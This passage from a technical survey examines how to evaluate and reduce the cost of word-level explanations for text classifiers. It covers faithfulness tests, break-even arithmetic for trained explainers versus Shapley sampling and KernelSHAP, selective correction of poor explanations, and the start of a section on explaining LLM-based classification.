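An unchanged L2E student would automatically fail this test, because it does not run the classifier when it explains a text. A fairer version would run MaRC on the randomised classifier and train a new student on the results. If the new student still marked "superb" and "laughed", it would be relying on its general knowledge of language. For RTP, randomising the shared layers would also destroy the explainer, so the test would reveal little unless the explanation part were retrained.

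Per-instance mask optimisation has done reasonably well on a mild form of the randomisation test. *Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) randomised only the last layer of a network and measured the rank correlation between the old and new explanations. A lower correlation suggests that a method is more sensitive to the classifier. BBMP, which optimises a mask for each input, scored 0.17, compared with 0.11 for SHAP and 0.49 for deleting one feature at a time.

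A low correlation can also come from noise. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows that adding random factors to an explanation can improve its result on this test. KernelSHAP's rankings, for example, can differ greatly between two runs on the same classifier. A useful test would therefore compare the change after randomisation with the change between two runs on the original classifier. According to the same paper, randomising the top layers leaves some properties of the network's activity nearly intact, so even a faithful explanation may keep some resemblance to the old one. The test would have to allow for this too.

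### What agreement with people can show

Agreement with human rationales is good evidence that readers will recognise the marked words as relevant, but much weaker evidence about how the classifier works. For this reason, De Cao and colleagues decided not to use human rationales to test DiffMask. They wanted explanations that reveal a classifier's faults, which usually occur where it behaves differently from a person. An explainer chosen for its agreement with people could hide these faults.

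On film reviews, the two-player model of Brinner and Zarrieß agreed with people more than any per-instance method did, with a token F1 of 0.449, but its comprehensiveness was 0.210, slightly below the 0.238 for a random ranking. The scores come from different classifiers, so the exact order is uncertain, but the model's agreement with people clearly did not come with high comprehensiveness.

The same thing can happen with images. Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, trained a network to mark the important part of a photograph, either for a fixed classifier or for a collection of classifiers that kept training alongside it. Using the collection made the marked regions match human-drawn boxes better, reducing localisation error from 35.7% to 33.4%. But a score based on how confidently a classifier recognises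 the marked region worsened from 0.07 to 0.13 (lower is better). Phang and colleagues warn that masks trained against many classifiers may be inadequate for interpreting a specific one.

Lu and Ma conclude, more optimistically, that faithfulness and plausibility can complement each other. They compared six per-instance methods on film-review sentences, requests to voice assistants and newsgroup posts, and found that Shapley values and LIME did best on both qualities. In the first two datasets, over 60% of the four words these methods ranked as most important matched the reference explanations.

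The evidence for plausibility is weak, however. The reference explanations came from GPT-4, which had been checked against only one researcher (rank correlations of 0.71 to 0.86). The texts in the first two datasets were very short, averaging seven to nine words. Two random sets of four words from such a text would share about half their words, so a 60% overlap is only slightly better than chance. Over the full ranking of words, all the methods correlated only weakly with GPT-4.

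A training experiment gives more mixed results. In *Diagnostics-Guided Explanation Generation* (2021), Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues trained models without human rationales to classify texts and select sentences as explanations. They then added a reward for faithfulness, which was higher when the selected sentences preserved the model's decision and the remaining sentences did not. The table shows the F1 score for agreement with the sentences people marked. FEVER is a dataset for checking factual claims.

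| Training | Film reviews | FEVER | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| No additional reward | 50.0 | 56.1 | 34.8 |
| Reward for faithfulness | 64.6 | 51.6 | 24.4 |
| Reward for consistency | 63.8 | 46.9 | 38.1 |

Rewarding faithfulness raised agreement with people on film reviews and lowered it on the other two datasets, though the MultiRC scores varied considerably between runs. Rewarding consistency, which only required explanations to stay similar when some random words were missing, raised agreement on film reviews almost as much. A gain in agreement is therefore not enough to tell whether faithfulness or consistency improved.

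Film reviews may be a favourable case for agreement with people, because a sentiment classifier and a person often rely on the same adjectives. Even so, a classifier need not use every word that people mark. *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales* (2020) finds that human rationales tend to be redundant when the task is to classify a single text. If a person marks ten words and the classifier needs only two of them, a short faithful rationale will have low recall.

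Low agreement with people could therefore come from either the explainer or the classifier. If other evidence shows that the explanation is faithful, disagreement is useful because it shows that the classifier relies on something people would not. In the beer reviews, for example, the sentences people had marked often failed to preserve the network's prediction.

That other evidence also has problems, because different tests rank the methods differently. Pruthi and colleagues ranked seven methods by how well their explanations helped a student model learn to imitate a classifier. Attention weights and Integrated Gradients helped most, while LIME and simple gradients helped least. In Lu and Ma's experiments, however, LIME scored much better than both attention and Integrated Gradients on sufficiency and comprehensiveness. The methods also select different words. When Pruthi and colleagues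 compared the top 10% of words for sentiment classification, LIME's selection overlapped with each other method's by only 11 to 16%, compared with the 10% expected by chance.

Optimising the scores makes them still harder to interpret. With the fragment-detecting wrapper built by Hsia and colleagues, even random words scored higher on comprehensiveness (0.65) than LIME's explanations of the original classifier (0.38). They call this an example of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being useful once people optimise for it. RTP has no such wrapper, but its training optimises the masks for quantities close to sufficiency and comprehensiveness, and can also change the classifier. Its high scores on film reviews would be stronger evidence of faithfulness if RTP also found a planted shortcut that people would never mark.

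## Computing cost and the number of explanations at which training pays off

On film reviews, Shapley sampling explained the standard classifier more faithfully than MaRC's trained student did. But Shapley sampling runs the classifier about 12,500 times to explain a 500-word text, while the student does not run it. The choice therefore also depends on how many texts someone needs to explain.

### Runs of the classifier per text

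Most of the computation goes into forward passes, which compute the classifier's output, and backward passes, which compute how that output would respond to a small change in each word. For an explanation, a backward pass takes about as much arithmetic as a forward pass, provided the program skips the gradients for the classifier's weights. The table gives the number of each for a 500-word text, using the settings that Brinner and Zarrieß chose for Integrated Gradients, LIME and Shapley sampling.

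| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, 50 steps | 50 | 50 |
| LIME, 50 altered texts | 50 | 0 |
| Occlusion, one word at a time | 501 | 0 |
| Shapley sampling, 25 orders | about 12,500 | 0 |
| MaRC | hundreds | hundreds |
| Trained explainer | 1, through the explainer | 0 |

Brinner and Zarrieß write in their RTP paper that MaRC and Shapley sampling both need hundreds of forward passes per rationale. With 25 orders, Shapley sampling needs more than that for texts longer than about 40 words.

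Doubling the length of a text at least quadruples the computation needed for occlusion and Shapley sampling, because they need twice as many passes and each pass through a transformer takes at least twice as much computation. For LIME with a fixed number of altered texts, or for a trained explainer, only the computation per pass increases. When a review is too long for BERT, MaRC has to optimise a separate mask for each piece.

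### Measured times

Yang and colleagues timed explanations of BERT classifiers on an Nvidia A100, a graphics processor (GPU) for data centres. These are the average times per text in seconds:

| Method | Yelp reviews | MNLI sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 25 masks | 1.92 | 0.33 |
| KernelSHAP, 200 masks | 3.47 | 2.04 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 masks | 33.40 | 20.39 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 masks | 123.29 | 89.48 |
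| Shapley sampling, 25 orders | 183.72 | 128.07 |
| Trained explainer | under 0.05 | under 0.05 |

Yang and colleagues write in their introduction that KernelSHAP takes about 183 seconds per Yelp review, but their results table gives that time for Shapley sampling. The table is almost certainly right, because KernelSHAP took only 123 seconds even with 8,000 masks. With the common setting of 200 masks, it took 3.47 seconds, so relying on the figure in the introduction would overestimate the time saved over that setting by a factor of about fifty.

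The times also depend on how the program used the GPU. With 200 masks or more, KernelSHAP took 0.015 to 0.017 seconds per mask on Yelp. The trained explainer, itself a BERT model, took about as long (0.017 seconds) to process one film-review sentence, so KernelSHAP apparently processed its masked texts one at a time. A GPU can process many short texts together, which would make KernelSHAP faster and reduce the trained explainer's advantage.

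The time for Shapley sampling looks too long. At 0.015 seconds per run, 183.72 seconds is enough for about 12,000 runs, or 25 orderings of about 490 tokens. The same calculation for MNLI gives about 460 tokens, although its sentence pairs are usually only a few dozen words long. Both counts are close to BERT's limit of 512 tokens, so the program may have sampled the padding after each text as well as the words. If so, skipping the padding would make it many times faster on MNLI and probably several times faster on Yelp.

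Situ and colleagues timed L2E on a Tesla K80, a much older GPU. The table gives the average time per film review, and the reviews average 666 words.

| Method | Seconds per review | Time relative to L2E's student |
|---|---|---|
| L2E's student | 0.15 | 1 |
| Gradient | 0.7 | 5 |
| LRP | 1.48 | 10 |
| LIME | 90 | 600 |
| Occlusion | 131 | 870 |
| KernelSHAP | 649 | 4,300 |
| DeepSHAP | 1,135 | 7,600 |

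Situ and colleagues claim that L2E is up to 7.5 × 10⁴ times faster than its teachers, but the exponent is probably a misprint, since 1,135 divided by 0.15 is about 7.6 × 10³. Their results on shorter texts do not support the claimed figure either. The slowest teacher took about 129 seconds per news item and the student 0.01, a ratio of about 13,000. Even if the student's time had been rounded up from 0.005 seconds, the ratio would be only 26,000.

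KernelSHAP took seven times as long as LIME, although both ran the classifier on 500 altered versions of each review, so most of the difference must come from something other than the number of runs, such as the software. The gap was larger on news items, where LIME took about 2 seconds and KernelSHAP took over 100, using 1,000 altered texts each.

The student's advantage over gradients is much smaller and comes partly from having only 4 layers, compared with the film-review classifier's 12. An explainer as large as the classifier would save only about half the computation, by avoiding the backward pass. On news items, the gradient method took 0.06 seconds and the student 0.01, a difference no reader would notice. Speed is therefore a good reason to choose a trained explainer over search or sampling, but rarely over gradients.

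Bassan and colleagues compared their self-explaining BERT model with searches for sufficient words. The trained model took about 0.001 seconds per film review, while the algorithm of Carter and colleagues took 14.9 seconds and Anchors took 22.4 seconds. The Anchors average is too low. It must exclude the 20% of reviews on which Anchors failed to finish within ten minutes, since counting them would raise the average to at least 120 seconds.

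The searches took longer on SNLI (23.1 and 94.8 seconds) than on film reviews, although SNLI's sentence pairs are much shorter. Length cannot explain this, so the search settings or the software probably mattered more. These times are a poor guide to how long the same searches would take on another dataset.

Brinner and Zarrieß report that MaRC takes two to three minutes per text with BERT, depending on the text's length, on hardware they describe only as modern. They consider this too slow for many real-time uses.

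### The break-even number

Training an explainer has a large initial cost, which the savings on each later text gradually repay. Suppose a per-instance method takes s seconds per text, so that N new texts take N · s seconds. Training an explainer first requires n · t seconds to run the teacher on n training texts, at t seconds each, and then T seconds to train the network. After that, each new text takes a seconds. The two approaches cost the same when

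N · s = n · t + T + N · a

which gives

N = (n · t + T) / (s − a)

On Yelp, about 5,000 training reviews were enough for most of the trained explainer's agreement with its teacher. With Shapley sampling as the teacher, t is 183.72 seconds, so scoring these reviews takes 918,600 seconds, or more than ten days on one A100. If a is 0.05 seconds and T is left out, the break-even number against KernelSHAP with 200 masks is

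N = 5,000 · 183.72 / (3.47 − 0.05) ≈ 268,600

Compared with Shapley sampling itself, N is 918,600 / 183.67, or about 5,000. N therefore depends heavily on which method the user would otherwise have run. A fair comparison is with a per-instance method of similar quality, so the table also gives each method's rank correlation with the teacher. The trained explainer's correlation was 0.61 when it was trained on the full training set.

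| Per-instance method | Seconds per review | Rank correlation with the teacher | Break-even number |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 masks | 3.47 | 0.24 | 268,600 |
| Shapley sampling, 3 orders | about 22 | 0.60 | 41,800 |
| KernelSHAP, 2,000 masks | 33.40 | 0.51 | 27,500 |
| KernelSHAP, 8,000 masks | 123.29 | 0.70 | 7,500 |
| Shapley sampling, 25 orders | 183.72 | 0.84 | 5,000 |

The time for three orders is an estimate based on the assumption that time grows in proportion to the number of orders. The three-order version came almost as close to the teacher as the trained explainer, and took less time than KernelSHAP with 2,000 masks. Someone satisfied with the trained explainer's quality can therefore expect to break even at about 42,000 reviews, not 5,000 or 268,600.

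On MNLI, training is harder to justify. The trained explainer's correlation of 0.42 was about the same as that of Shapley sampling with only two orders (0.41), which would take about 10 seconds per text. Scoring the roughly 7,850 training texts at 128 seconds each would take almost twelve days, so training would save computing time only after about 99,000 explanations. Yang and colleagues used published scores, but anyone explaining their own classifier would have to compute them.

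When the teacher is also the alternative, s equals t. If the trained explainer's own time is negligible, the formula then simplifies to

N ≈ n + T / s

The break-even number N is close to the number of training texts when the teacher is slow, but training time raises it more when the teacher is fast. L2E's film-review data had 2,864 training texts, and the gradient teacher took 0.7 seconds per text. The full formula then gives an N of about 3,600 if training time is ignored and 10,200 if training takes an hour. With Shapley sampling as the teacher on Yelp, an hour of training would add only 20 reviews to the 5,000.

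The formula counts only new texts. If the user needs explanations of the training texts anyway, the teacher's computing time on them is not extra. Someone who has already explained 5,000 reviews with Shapley sampling can train an explainer on the results in little more than T, and will start saving time soon afterwards.

### Costs outside the formula

A post hoc explainer is trained for one classifier. When the classifier is updated, its reasons for a decision may change even if the decision stays the same, so the teacher has to score the training texts again. If that happens every month, N is the number of explanations needed each month to offset the computation used in training. When the alternative is KernelSHAP with 200 masks, this is almost 9,000 reviews a day. New kinds of text may not require retraining. The explainer trained on Yelp still matched KernelSHAP with 100 masks on film-review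 sentences, and took 0.017 seconds per sentence instead of 1.6.

Methods without a teacher avoid n · t but take longer to train. FastSHAP needed three days (259,200 seconds) on an A100 when Yang and colleagues adapted it to text, so it would break even with KernelSHAP using 200 masks at about 75,800 explanations. However, FastSHAP's rankings on Yelp were further from the reference scores than KernelSHAP's, so it would not have been worth training even for more reviews than that.

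RTP needs no teacher either, and marking the words adds hardly any time to classifying a text. Training takes longer because the altered copies of each text require a second forward pass. Brinner and Zarrieß also had to train for more epochs (passes through the training data) because the masks take longer to learn than the classification.

Bassan and colleagues report that their method doubles the computation of ordinary training, except in versions that use more demanding ways of replacing words. If ordinary training takes an hour, the method would make up the extra hour after about 240 film reviews, compared with searching for sufficient words at 14.9 seconds each. This is far below the break-even numbers for Yelp, but the method requires replacing the classifier, which may reduce accuracy, as described earlier.

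Memory can also be a limit. A separate explainer takes up memory alongside the classifier, and a BERT model of the usual size needs about 440 megabytes at standard precision. Training with FastSHAP requires even more memory, because the GPU has to hold both the explainer and a classifier that runs on dozens of masked copies of each text. Gradient methods and MaRC need no second network, but they have to store every layer's output until the backward pass has used it.

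Total computing time is also a poor guide to how long a user has to wait. A moderator who wants to see why a post was flagged cannot wait three minutes, so a trained explainer may be worthwhile even if it produces far fewer explanations than the break-even number. An auditor examining 500 past decisions can leave Shapley sampling running for about 26 hours, much less than the ten days needed to score the training texts.

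### Training on cheap, noisy scores

In the Yelp example, the teacher uses the most computing time, at 183.72 seconds per review. Covert and colleagues propose stochastic amortisation, which trains the explainer on quick, noisy estimates instead of nearly exact scores. They require the estimates to be unbiased, meaning that the estimates would be right on average if the teacher ran many times on the same text.

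Suppose the true score of "superb" is 0.30, and a quick teacher gives 0.10 half the time and 0.50 the other half. If the explainer predicts φ, its average squared error is

½ · (φ − 0.10)² + ½ · (φ − 0.50)² = (φ − 0.30)² + 0.04

The noise adds 0.04 to the error whatever the explainer predicts, so the error is still lowest at the true score. If the teacher gave 0.20 and 0.60 instead, the error would be lowest at their average, 0.40, and more training texts would not correct this bias. Unbiased noise only slows learning. For a simple linear explainer, Covert and colleagues proved an upper limit on the remaining error that grows with the noise and falls in inverse proportion to the number of training steps.

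This argument relies on the squared error, which Yang and colleagues also used. It does not apply directly to L2E's labelling version, which sorts scores into groups before training, because a score that is right on average can still fall into the wrong group most of the time.

Covert and colleagues tested the idea on photographs divided into 196 patches. They trained a network on KernelSHAP scores computed from only 512 masks per image, and measured its error against scores computed from a million masks. The network's predictions were much more accurate than the scores it was trained on, with about the same error as KernelSHAP using 10,000 to 40,000 masks.

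They also gave both approaches the same total amount of computation. KernelSHAP alone used 2,440 masks per image, while the trained network learned from scores based on 2,257 masks, which left enough computation for training. The network had the lower error for every dataset size from 250 to 10,000 images. In this experiment, the images to be explained were also the training images, so the network improved explanations that the user would have computed anyway. Training can therefore be worthwhile with as few as 250 examples, far fewer than you would expect from the break-even numbers for Yelp.

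SGD-Shapley, a teacher that Covert and colleagues knew to be biased, gave poor results, as their theory predicts. KernelSHAP is also slightly biased, but the bias shrinks as the number of masks grows. LIME was harder to learn from because the size of its scores varied from one image to another, though the network still improved on the noisy scores.

On Yelp, the same idea would use one random order per review instead of 25. Each order gives an unbiased estimate. With only one, t would fall to about 7.3 seconds, and the computing time for 5,000 reviews would fall from ten days to about ten hours. The break-even number against KernelSHAP with 200 masks would fall from 268,600 to about 10,700. However, the scores would have 25 times the variance, and 5,000 reviews might no longer be enough. With 20,000 reviews, the break-even number would be about 43,000, less than a sixth of the original.

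Covert and colleagues tested images and tables, not text, and warn that very noisy scores could make training ineffective. They found no way to tell in advance how much computation the scores need. Yang and colleagues suggest trying faster teachers but did not test any. The closest evidence for text comes from L2E, whose student scored far better on film-review sentences than the noisy KernelSHAP explanations it had learned from.

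### Exact Shapley values without training

Faster per-instance methods reduce s, which raises the break-even number. If s falls to a or below, training never saves time. Recent work has greatly reduced s for some types of model. *QuadraSHAP* (Mohammadi, Reznikov and colleagues, 2026) computes exact Shapley values for models whose output is a product of one factor per feature, or a weighted sum of such products.

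Naive Bayes, a simple text classifier, has this form when it expresses its result as odds, the probability of one class divided by that of the other. Suppose the odds that a review is positive start at 1, "superb" multiplies them by 2 and "laughed" multiplies them by 3. Both words together give odds of 6. "Superb" adds 1 if it comes first and 3 if it comes after "laughed", so its Shapley value is 2. QuadraSHAP gets the same result from an integral:

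φ_i = (u_i − 1) · ∫ Π_{j≠i} (1 − z + z · u_j) dz, for z from 0 to 1

Here u_i is the factor for word i, and the product covers all the other words. For "superb", the integrand is 1 + 2z and the integral is 2. For "laughed", the formula gives 3, and the two values add up to the total increase of 5.

The variable z acts as the probability that each of the other words is present. Because the factors are multiplied, the average over all sets of other words can be calculated directly, without going through every set. The expression inside the integral is a polynomial, so Gauss–Legendre quadrature gives its exact integral from a weighted sum of its values at a few points. For d words, d/2 points, rounded up, are enough. A twenty-word text needs ten points, compared with 524,288 sets for each word in the original definition.

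The saving is largest for models with many features. On a medical survival model with 396,065 features, Mohammadi and colleagues computed exact values in about five minutes per explanation on a GPU. If the user accepts a small error, the program calculates in advance how many points are enough to stay within it. With a tolerance of one millionth, the average time fell to 0.36 seconds. The guarantee covers the error from using fewer points, but not rounding errors.

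QuadraSHAP also covers decision trees and some kernel methods, which compare a new example with stored ones. Two other methods from 2026, TreeGrad-Shap and Quadrature-TreeSHAP, use the same type of quadrature for decision trees. There is little reason to train an explainer to save time on these models. BERT's layers, however, combine words in ways that do not reduce to a manageable number of products, so Shapley values for transformer classifiers still require sampling or a trained approximation.

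## Correcting a trained explainer's output for a single text

A trained explainer uses the same small amount of computing time on every text, including those it explains badly. Someone with more computing time can start from the explainer's output and refine it by running the classifier on altered copies of the text. They can do this for every text, or only for those where the explainer's output is likely to be poor.

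### Adding sampled orders to the prediction

Yang and colleagues combine their trained explainer with Shapley sampling in a procedure they call local adaptation:

1. The trained explainer predicts a score for every word. Ordinary Shapley sampling would start each score at zero.
2. The program draws a random order, as in Shapley sampling, and adds each word's effect on the probability to its score.
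3. After m orders, it divides every score by m.

The correction changes only the scores for this text, not the explainer. Yang and colleagues expect sampling to find important words that the explainer misses, such as rare ones.

In the earlier example, "superb" and "laughed" each have a Shapley value of 0.30. Suppose the explainer predicts 0.50 and 0.10. The first word in an order adds 0.50 and the second adds 0.10, so using each order once adds 0.60 to each prediction, for totals of 1.10 and 0.70. The program divides these by 2, which gives 0.55 and 0.35. These scores sum to 0.90 instead of 0.60 because each total contains three values, the prediction and two contributions. Dividing by m + 1, which is 3 here, would give 0.37 and 0.23, both closer to 0.30 than the predictions. The divisor does not affect the ranking of the words, but it matters to anyone who reads the scores as amounts of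 probability.

The table gives the rank correlation with the reference scores, which come from 25 orders.

| Orders per text | Yelp, sampling alone | Yelp, with the prediction | MNLI, sampling alone | MNLI, with the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 0.61 | – | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.47 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.69 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 5 | 0.69 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.57 |

On Yelp, three orders with the prediction work as well as five without it. The benefit of adding the prediction falls from 0.12 with two orders to 0.02 with five, partly because the prediction counts as one more order, so its share of the result falls from a third to a sixth. That share may be too small, since the prediction alone ranked the words about as well as three orders did. If its squared error was also similar to that of three orders, and independent of the sampling noise, the best share with five orders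 would be 3/8.

Local adaptation is also slow. One order takes about 7.3 seconds on Yelp, so using two orders raises the time per review from under 0.05 seconds to about 15 seconds. This raises the correlation by 0.03.

### Sampling only the prediction's error

Averaging dilutes the explainer's error but does not remove it. Witter, Liu and Musco (2025), in *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values*, use sampling differently. They approximate the classifier's response v to masked inputs with a simpler function f, compute the Shapley values of f exactly, and sample only to estimate those of the difference:

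φ_i(v) = φ_i(f) + φ_i(v − f)

They fit f separately for each explanation, but a trained explainer could supply it. In the example, f would be 0.30 plus the predicted score of each word present. With predictions of 0.50 for "superb" and 0.10 for "laughed", f is wrong only when "laughed" is present without "superb", where it gives 0.40 instead of 0.80. The Shapley values of this shortfall are −0.20 for "superb" and 0.20 for "laughed". Adding them to the predictions gives 0.30 for each word, which is its exact Shapley value.

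With unbiased sampling, the corrected scores are right on average however poor the prediction, as long as the prediction does not depend on the masks used to correct it. A better prediction only reduces the noise. However, this correction would achieve nothing with the random orders of local adaptation, because adding "superb" raises f by 0.50 in every order. The prediction therefore cancels out, leaving ordinary Shapley sampling. Witter and colleagues instead use every masked input to estimate all the scores at once, and the prediction does not cancel in that case.

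Across eight datasets, their error was up to 6.5 times lower than KernelSHAP's. They used 10 to 640 runs per feature, and at that rate a 500-word text would take at least 5,000 runs. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) warns that a very flexible f can be unstable when fitted to few samples. An explainer already trained on other texts might avoid that problem, but neither paper tests one.

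### Estimating which explanations are poor

*Selective Explanations* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and Calmon, 2024) corrects only the explanations that are likely to be inaccurate. It proposes two ways of finding them, neither of which runs the classifier on altered copies of the new text.

The first, deep uncertainty, uses 20 explainers that differ only in their random seeds. It computes the variance of the 20 scores for each word, then averages these variances over the words. If half the explainers give "superb" a score of 0.50 and half give it 0.10, the text is a candidate for correction.

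The second, learned uncertainty, trains a small network to predict the explainer's error from the average of the text's word representations. The training target is the squared difference between the explainer's scores and a sampled explanation of the same text. Sampled explanations are noisy, so on average this target is

explainer's squared error + variance of the sampled explanation

The noise can make the detector rank texts in the wrong order. Suppose the explainer's squared error is 0.01 on one review and 0.04 on another, and the sampling variance is 0.05 and 0.01 respectively. The targets, which add the two, are then 0.06 and 0.05, so the detector learns to flag the first review before the second, even though the explainer did better on the first and sampling is less able to improve its explanation.

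The user decides what share of texts to correct, say 10%. The program then sets the threshold so that 10% of a separate set of calibration texts exceed it.

### Weighing the prediction against the sample

For a flagged text, Monteiro Paes and colleagues do not discard the prediction. They compute

corrected explanation = λ · prediction + (1 − λ) · sampled explanation

They group the calibration texts by estimated uncertainty and choose one λ for each group, so that the result comes as close as possible to a second sampled explanation. If the explainer's errors are independent of the sampling noise, the best weight is

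λ = sampling variance / (explainer's squared error + sampling variance)

If the squared error is 0.03 and the variance is 0.01, λ is 0.25 and the combination's expected squared error is 0.0075, lower than that of either part. The second sampled explanation can also be noisy, because independent noise in it does not change the best λ on average. Local adaptation instead gives the prediction the same weight on every text.

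### Results on reviews and toxic statements

Monteiro Paes and colleagues tested two text classifiers, a BERT model for Yelp reviews and a similar model for Toxigen, a set of toxic and harmless statements. They also used two tabular datasets, UCI-Adult, which covers people's incomes, and UCI-News, which covers how often readers share news articles. Each dataset had 4,000 examples, with half for training and a quarter for testing. For text, the explainer was a single linear layer on a language model's word representations, trained on explanations from 12 random orders. The reference explanations came from KernelSHAP with about 8,000 masks.

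The table shows the rank correlation between the estimated and actual squared error of the trained explainer.

| Detector | Yelp | Toxigen | UCI-Adult | UCI-News |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among 20 explainers | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| Network that predicts the error | 0.77 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.23 |

The network did better on both text datasets but poorly on UCI-News, so it needs checking on each new task. According to the preprint by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, the half of the Yelp reviews judged safest had an average error of 0.07, compared with 0.11 for all reviews. On Toxigen, the figures were 0.007 and 0.032. The other half therefore averaged about 0.15 on Yelp and 0.057 on Toxigen.

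The Toxigen result may be less impressive than it looks. If masking words hardly changes the classifier's output, all the scores are close to zero, so the squared error is small even when the words are ranked in the wrong order. A detector can then do well by predicting how large the scores are. The Toxigen texts with the lowest squared error did not consistently have the best word rankings, though the two measures agreed better on Yelp.

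Correcting 20% of the Yelp reviews with 12 random orders reduced the average error among the worst 5% of explanations by about 30%. The rest of the error remained either because the detector missed some reviews or because the correction was too noisy. Before correction, the worst 5% by rank correlation were negatively correlated with the reference, so they tended to rank unimportant words above important ones. Correcting half of all reviews made the correlation in the worst 5% positive.

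One review, for example, calls a pizza better than most chain pizza but "not amazing on the cheese". The classifier labelled the review negative. The trained explainer missed "not amazing", the corrected explanation marked it, and the squared error fell from 0.31 to 0.07.

On both Toxigen and Yelp, a weighted combination of the trained explainer's predictions and the sampled explanations was more accurate than either alone. Sampling alone was less accurate than the explainer on Toxigen but more accurate on Yelp.

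These gains partly reflect a weak explainer, since a better one leaves less to correct. Correcting 20% of the Yelp reviews raised the average rank correlation from about 0.2 to just over 0.3, whereas Yang and colleagues' explainer reached 0.61 without correction. The two studies used different references, but Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned a whole BERT model on ten times as many reviews. The reference was also noisy, because KernelSHAP's rankings vary between runs even with 8,000 masks.

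### The average cost

If the trained explainer takes a seconds per text, a correction takes s seconds and the program corrects a fraction q of the texts, then

average time per text = a + q · s

With a = 0.05, s = 3.47 (KernelSHAP with 200 masks) and q = 0.1, the average is 0.05 + 0.347 ≈ 0.40 seconds. This is almost nine times faster than running KernelSHAP on every text, but takes eight times as long as the trained explainer alone.

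KernelSHAP with 200 masks would probably add mostly noise, because it ranked the words in Yelp reviews much less accurately than the trained explainer did. The table compares it with Shapley sampling, assuming that time is proportional to the number of orders.

| Correction method | Seconds per correction | Average time, 10% corrected | Average time, 20% corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| KernelSHAP, 200 masks | 3.47 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
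| Shapley sampling, 5 orders | about 37 | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| Shapley sampling, 12 orders | about 88 | 8.9 | 17.7 |
| Shapley sampling, 25 orders | 183.72 | 18.4 | 36.8 |

Even when only one text in ten needs correcting, a useful correction method accounts for nearly all the computing time. Using the trained explainer on every review and correcting a tenth of them with five orders takes about as long in total as running KernelSHAP with 200 masks on every review. Individual waits also differ greatly from the average. With 12 orders, nine users in ten get an explanation at once and the tenth waits a minute and a half.

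The detector can add to the time each text takes. The small network adds almost none, but 20 separate BERT explainers at 0.05 seconds each would take one second per text. In the experiments by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, the 20 text explainers could share one language model and differ only in a linear layer, which would make them much faster to run.

### Unusual texts that the detector misses

Suppose again that the classifier relied on the rare phrase "start to finish" in the example review, but the trained explainer marks "superb" and "laughed". The detector learned from the same training texts as the explainer, and the phrase mattered in few of them. Because the review resembles many others that the explainer handled well, the detector is likely to predict a small error. Deep uncertainty has a similar weakness. It relies on disagreement among 20 explainers trained on the same texts with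 different random seeds, so it misses an error when they all make the same mistake.

The published tests cannot measure how often this happens, because Monteiro Paes and colleagues trained and tested on texts from the same dataset, and the detector's correlation with the error is an average over ordinary texts. The threshold also relies on new texts resembling the calibration texts. If a different kind of review leads the detector to flag 40% instead of 10%, the average time with 12 orders rises from 8.9 to 35 seconds. If it flags too few, the average time stays low and the user gets no warning.

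Mikriukov, Montavon and Höhne (2026), in *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, use the classifier's uncertainty as the warning instead. They measure how much the classifier's output varies among the members of an ensemble, or when they randomly switch off parts of the network. They suggest using a slower explanation method for uncertain inputs, or leaving those inputs unexplained.

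Their experiments on tables and images test how well uncertainty predicts unreliable explanations, and what happens when the program skips uncertain inputs. In a bean classification task, skipping the most uncertain half raised the stability of a random forest's explanations from 0.82 to 0.94, measured under small changes to the input. With LIME and a small neural network on wine data, stability fell slightly, from 0.75 to 0.73. Uncertainty could also fail to flag an unreliable explanation for the example review, because a classifier that has learned a shortcut such as "start to finish" may be very certain of its answer, and the program would then choose the explanation that takes less computation.

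A more reliable check is to run a slow method on a random sample of the texts that the detector did not flag. If none of 300 such texts has a seriously wrong explanation, the user can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of unflagged texts have one. With Shapley sampling at 25 orders, this check would take about 15 hours on Yelp. It estimates how often the detector misses a seriously wrong explanation, but it cannot find the ones missed in texts outside the sample.

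Another option is to correct the explainer's output slightly for every text, which removes the need for a detector. *Learn to Rank* (Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues, 2026) does this for images. Its trained explainer marks the important pixels in one pass, and the user can then refine the result with a few gradient steps through the classifier. For text, MaRC could similarly start from its student's mask instead of from nearly the whole review, and might then need far fewer steps.

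Refinement is only worthwhile if the per-instance method gives better explanations than the trained explainer. MaRC's student gave better explanations than MaRC on film reviews, so refining the student's output with more MaRC steps could bring back stray phrases that the student had learned to ignore.

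## Explaining classifications made by large language models

Many users now classify text with a large language model (LLM) instead of training a classifier. They give the model a review and an instruction such as "Answer positive or negative", and take its next word as the label. The probability of the positive class is then the probability the model assigns to the word "positive".

A program can still remove words and measure how that probability changes, but each run takes far more computation. Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly small LLM from Meta, has over 70 times as many parameters as the usual BERT, and the arithmetic per token grows roughly in proportion. Inputs are often longer too, because the prompt may contain instructions, examples or whole documents. Tan, Cheung and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* that LIME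 and SHAP (the family that includes KernelSHAP) need 100 to 1,000 LLM calls per text, which they consider impractical.

Many companies also access their model only through an API, which returns the output but not the network's internal values. They therefore cannot use MaRC or any other method that needs gradients. If the API does not return probabilities either, they can see only whether the label changes.

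### ContextCite: a sparse model for one input

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduce the number of runs by usually scoring sentences instead of words, and by assuming that only a few of them matter. Their per-instance method draws random masks that each remove about half the sentences. For each mask it computes p, the probability that the model would still give its original response. It then fits a linear model like LIME's, but to the log-odds:

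log(p / (1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_n s_n

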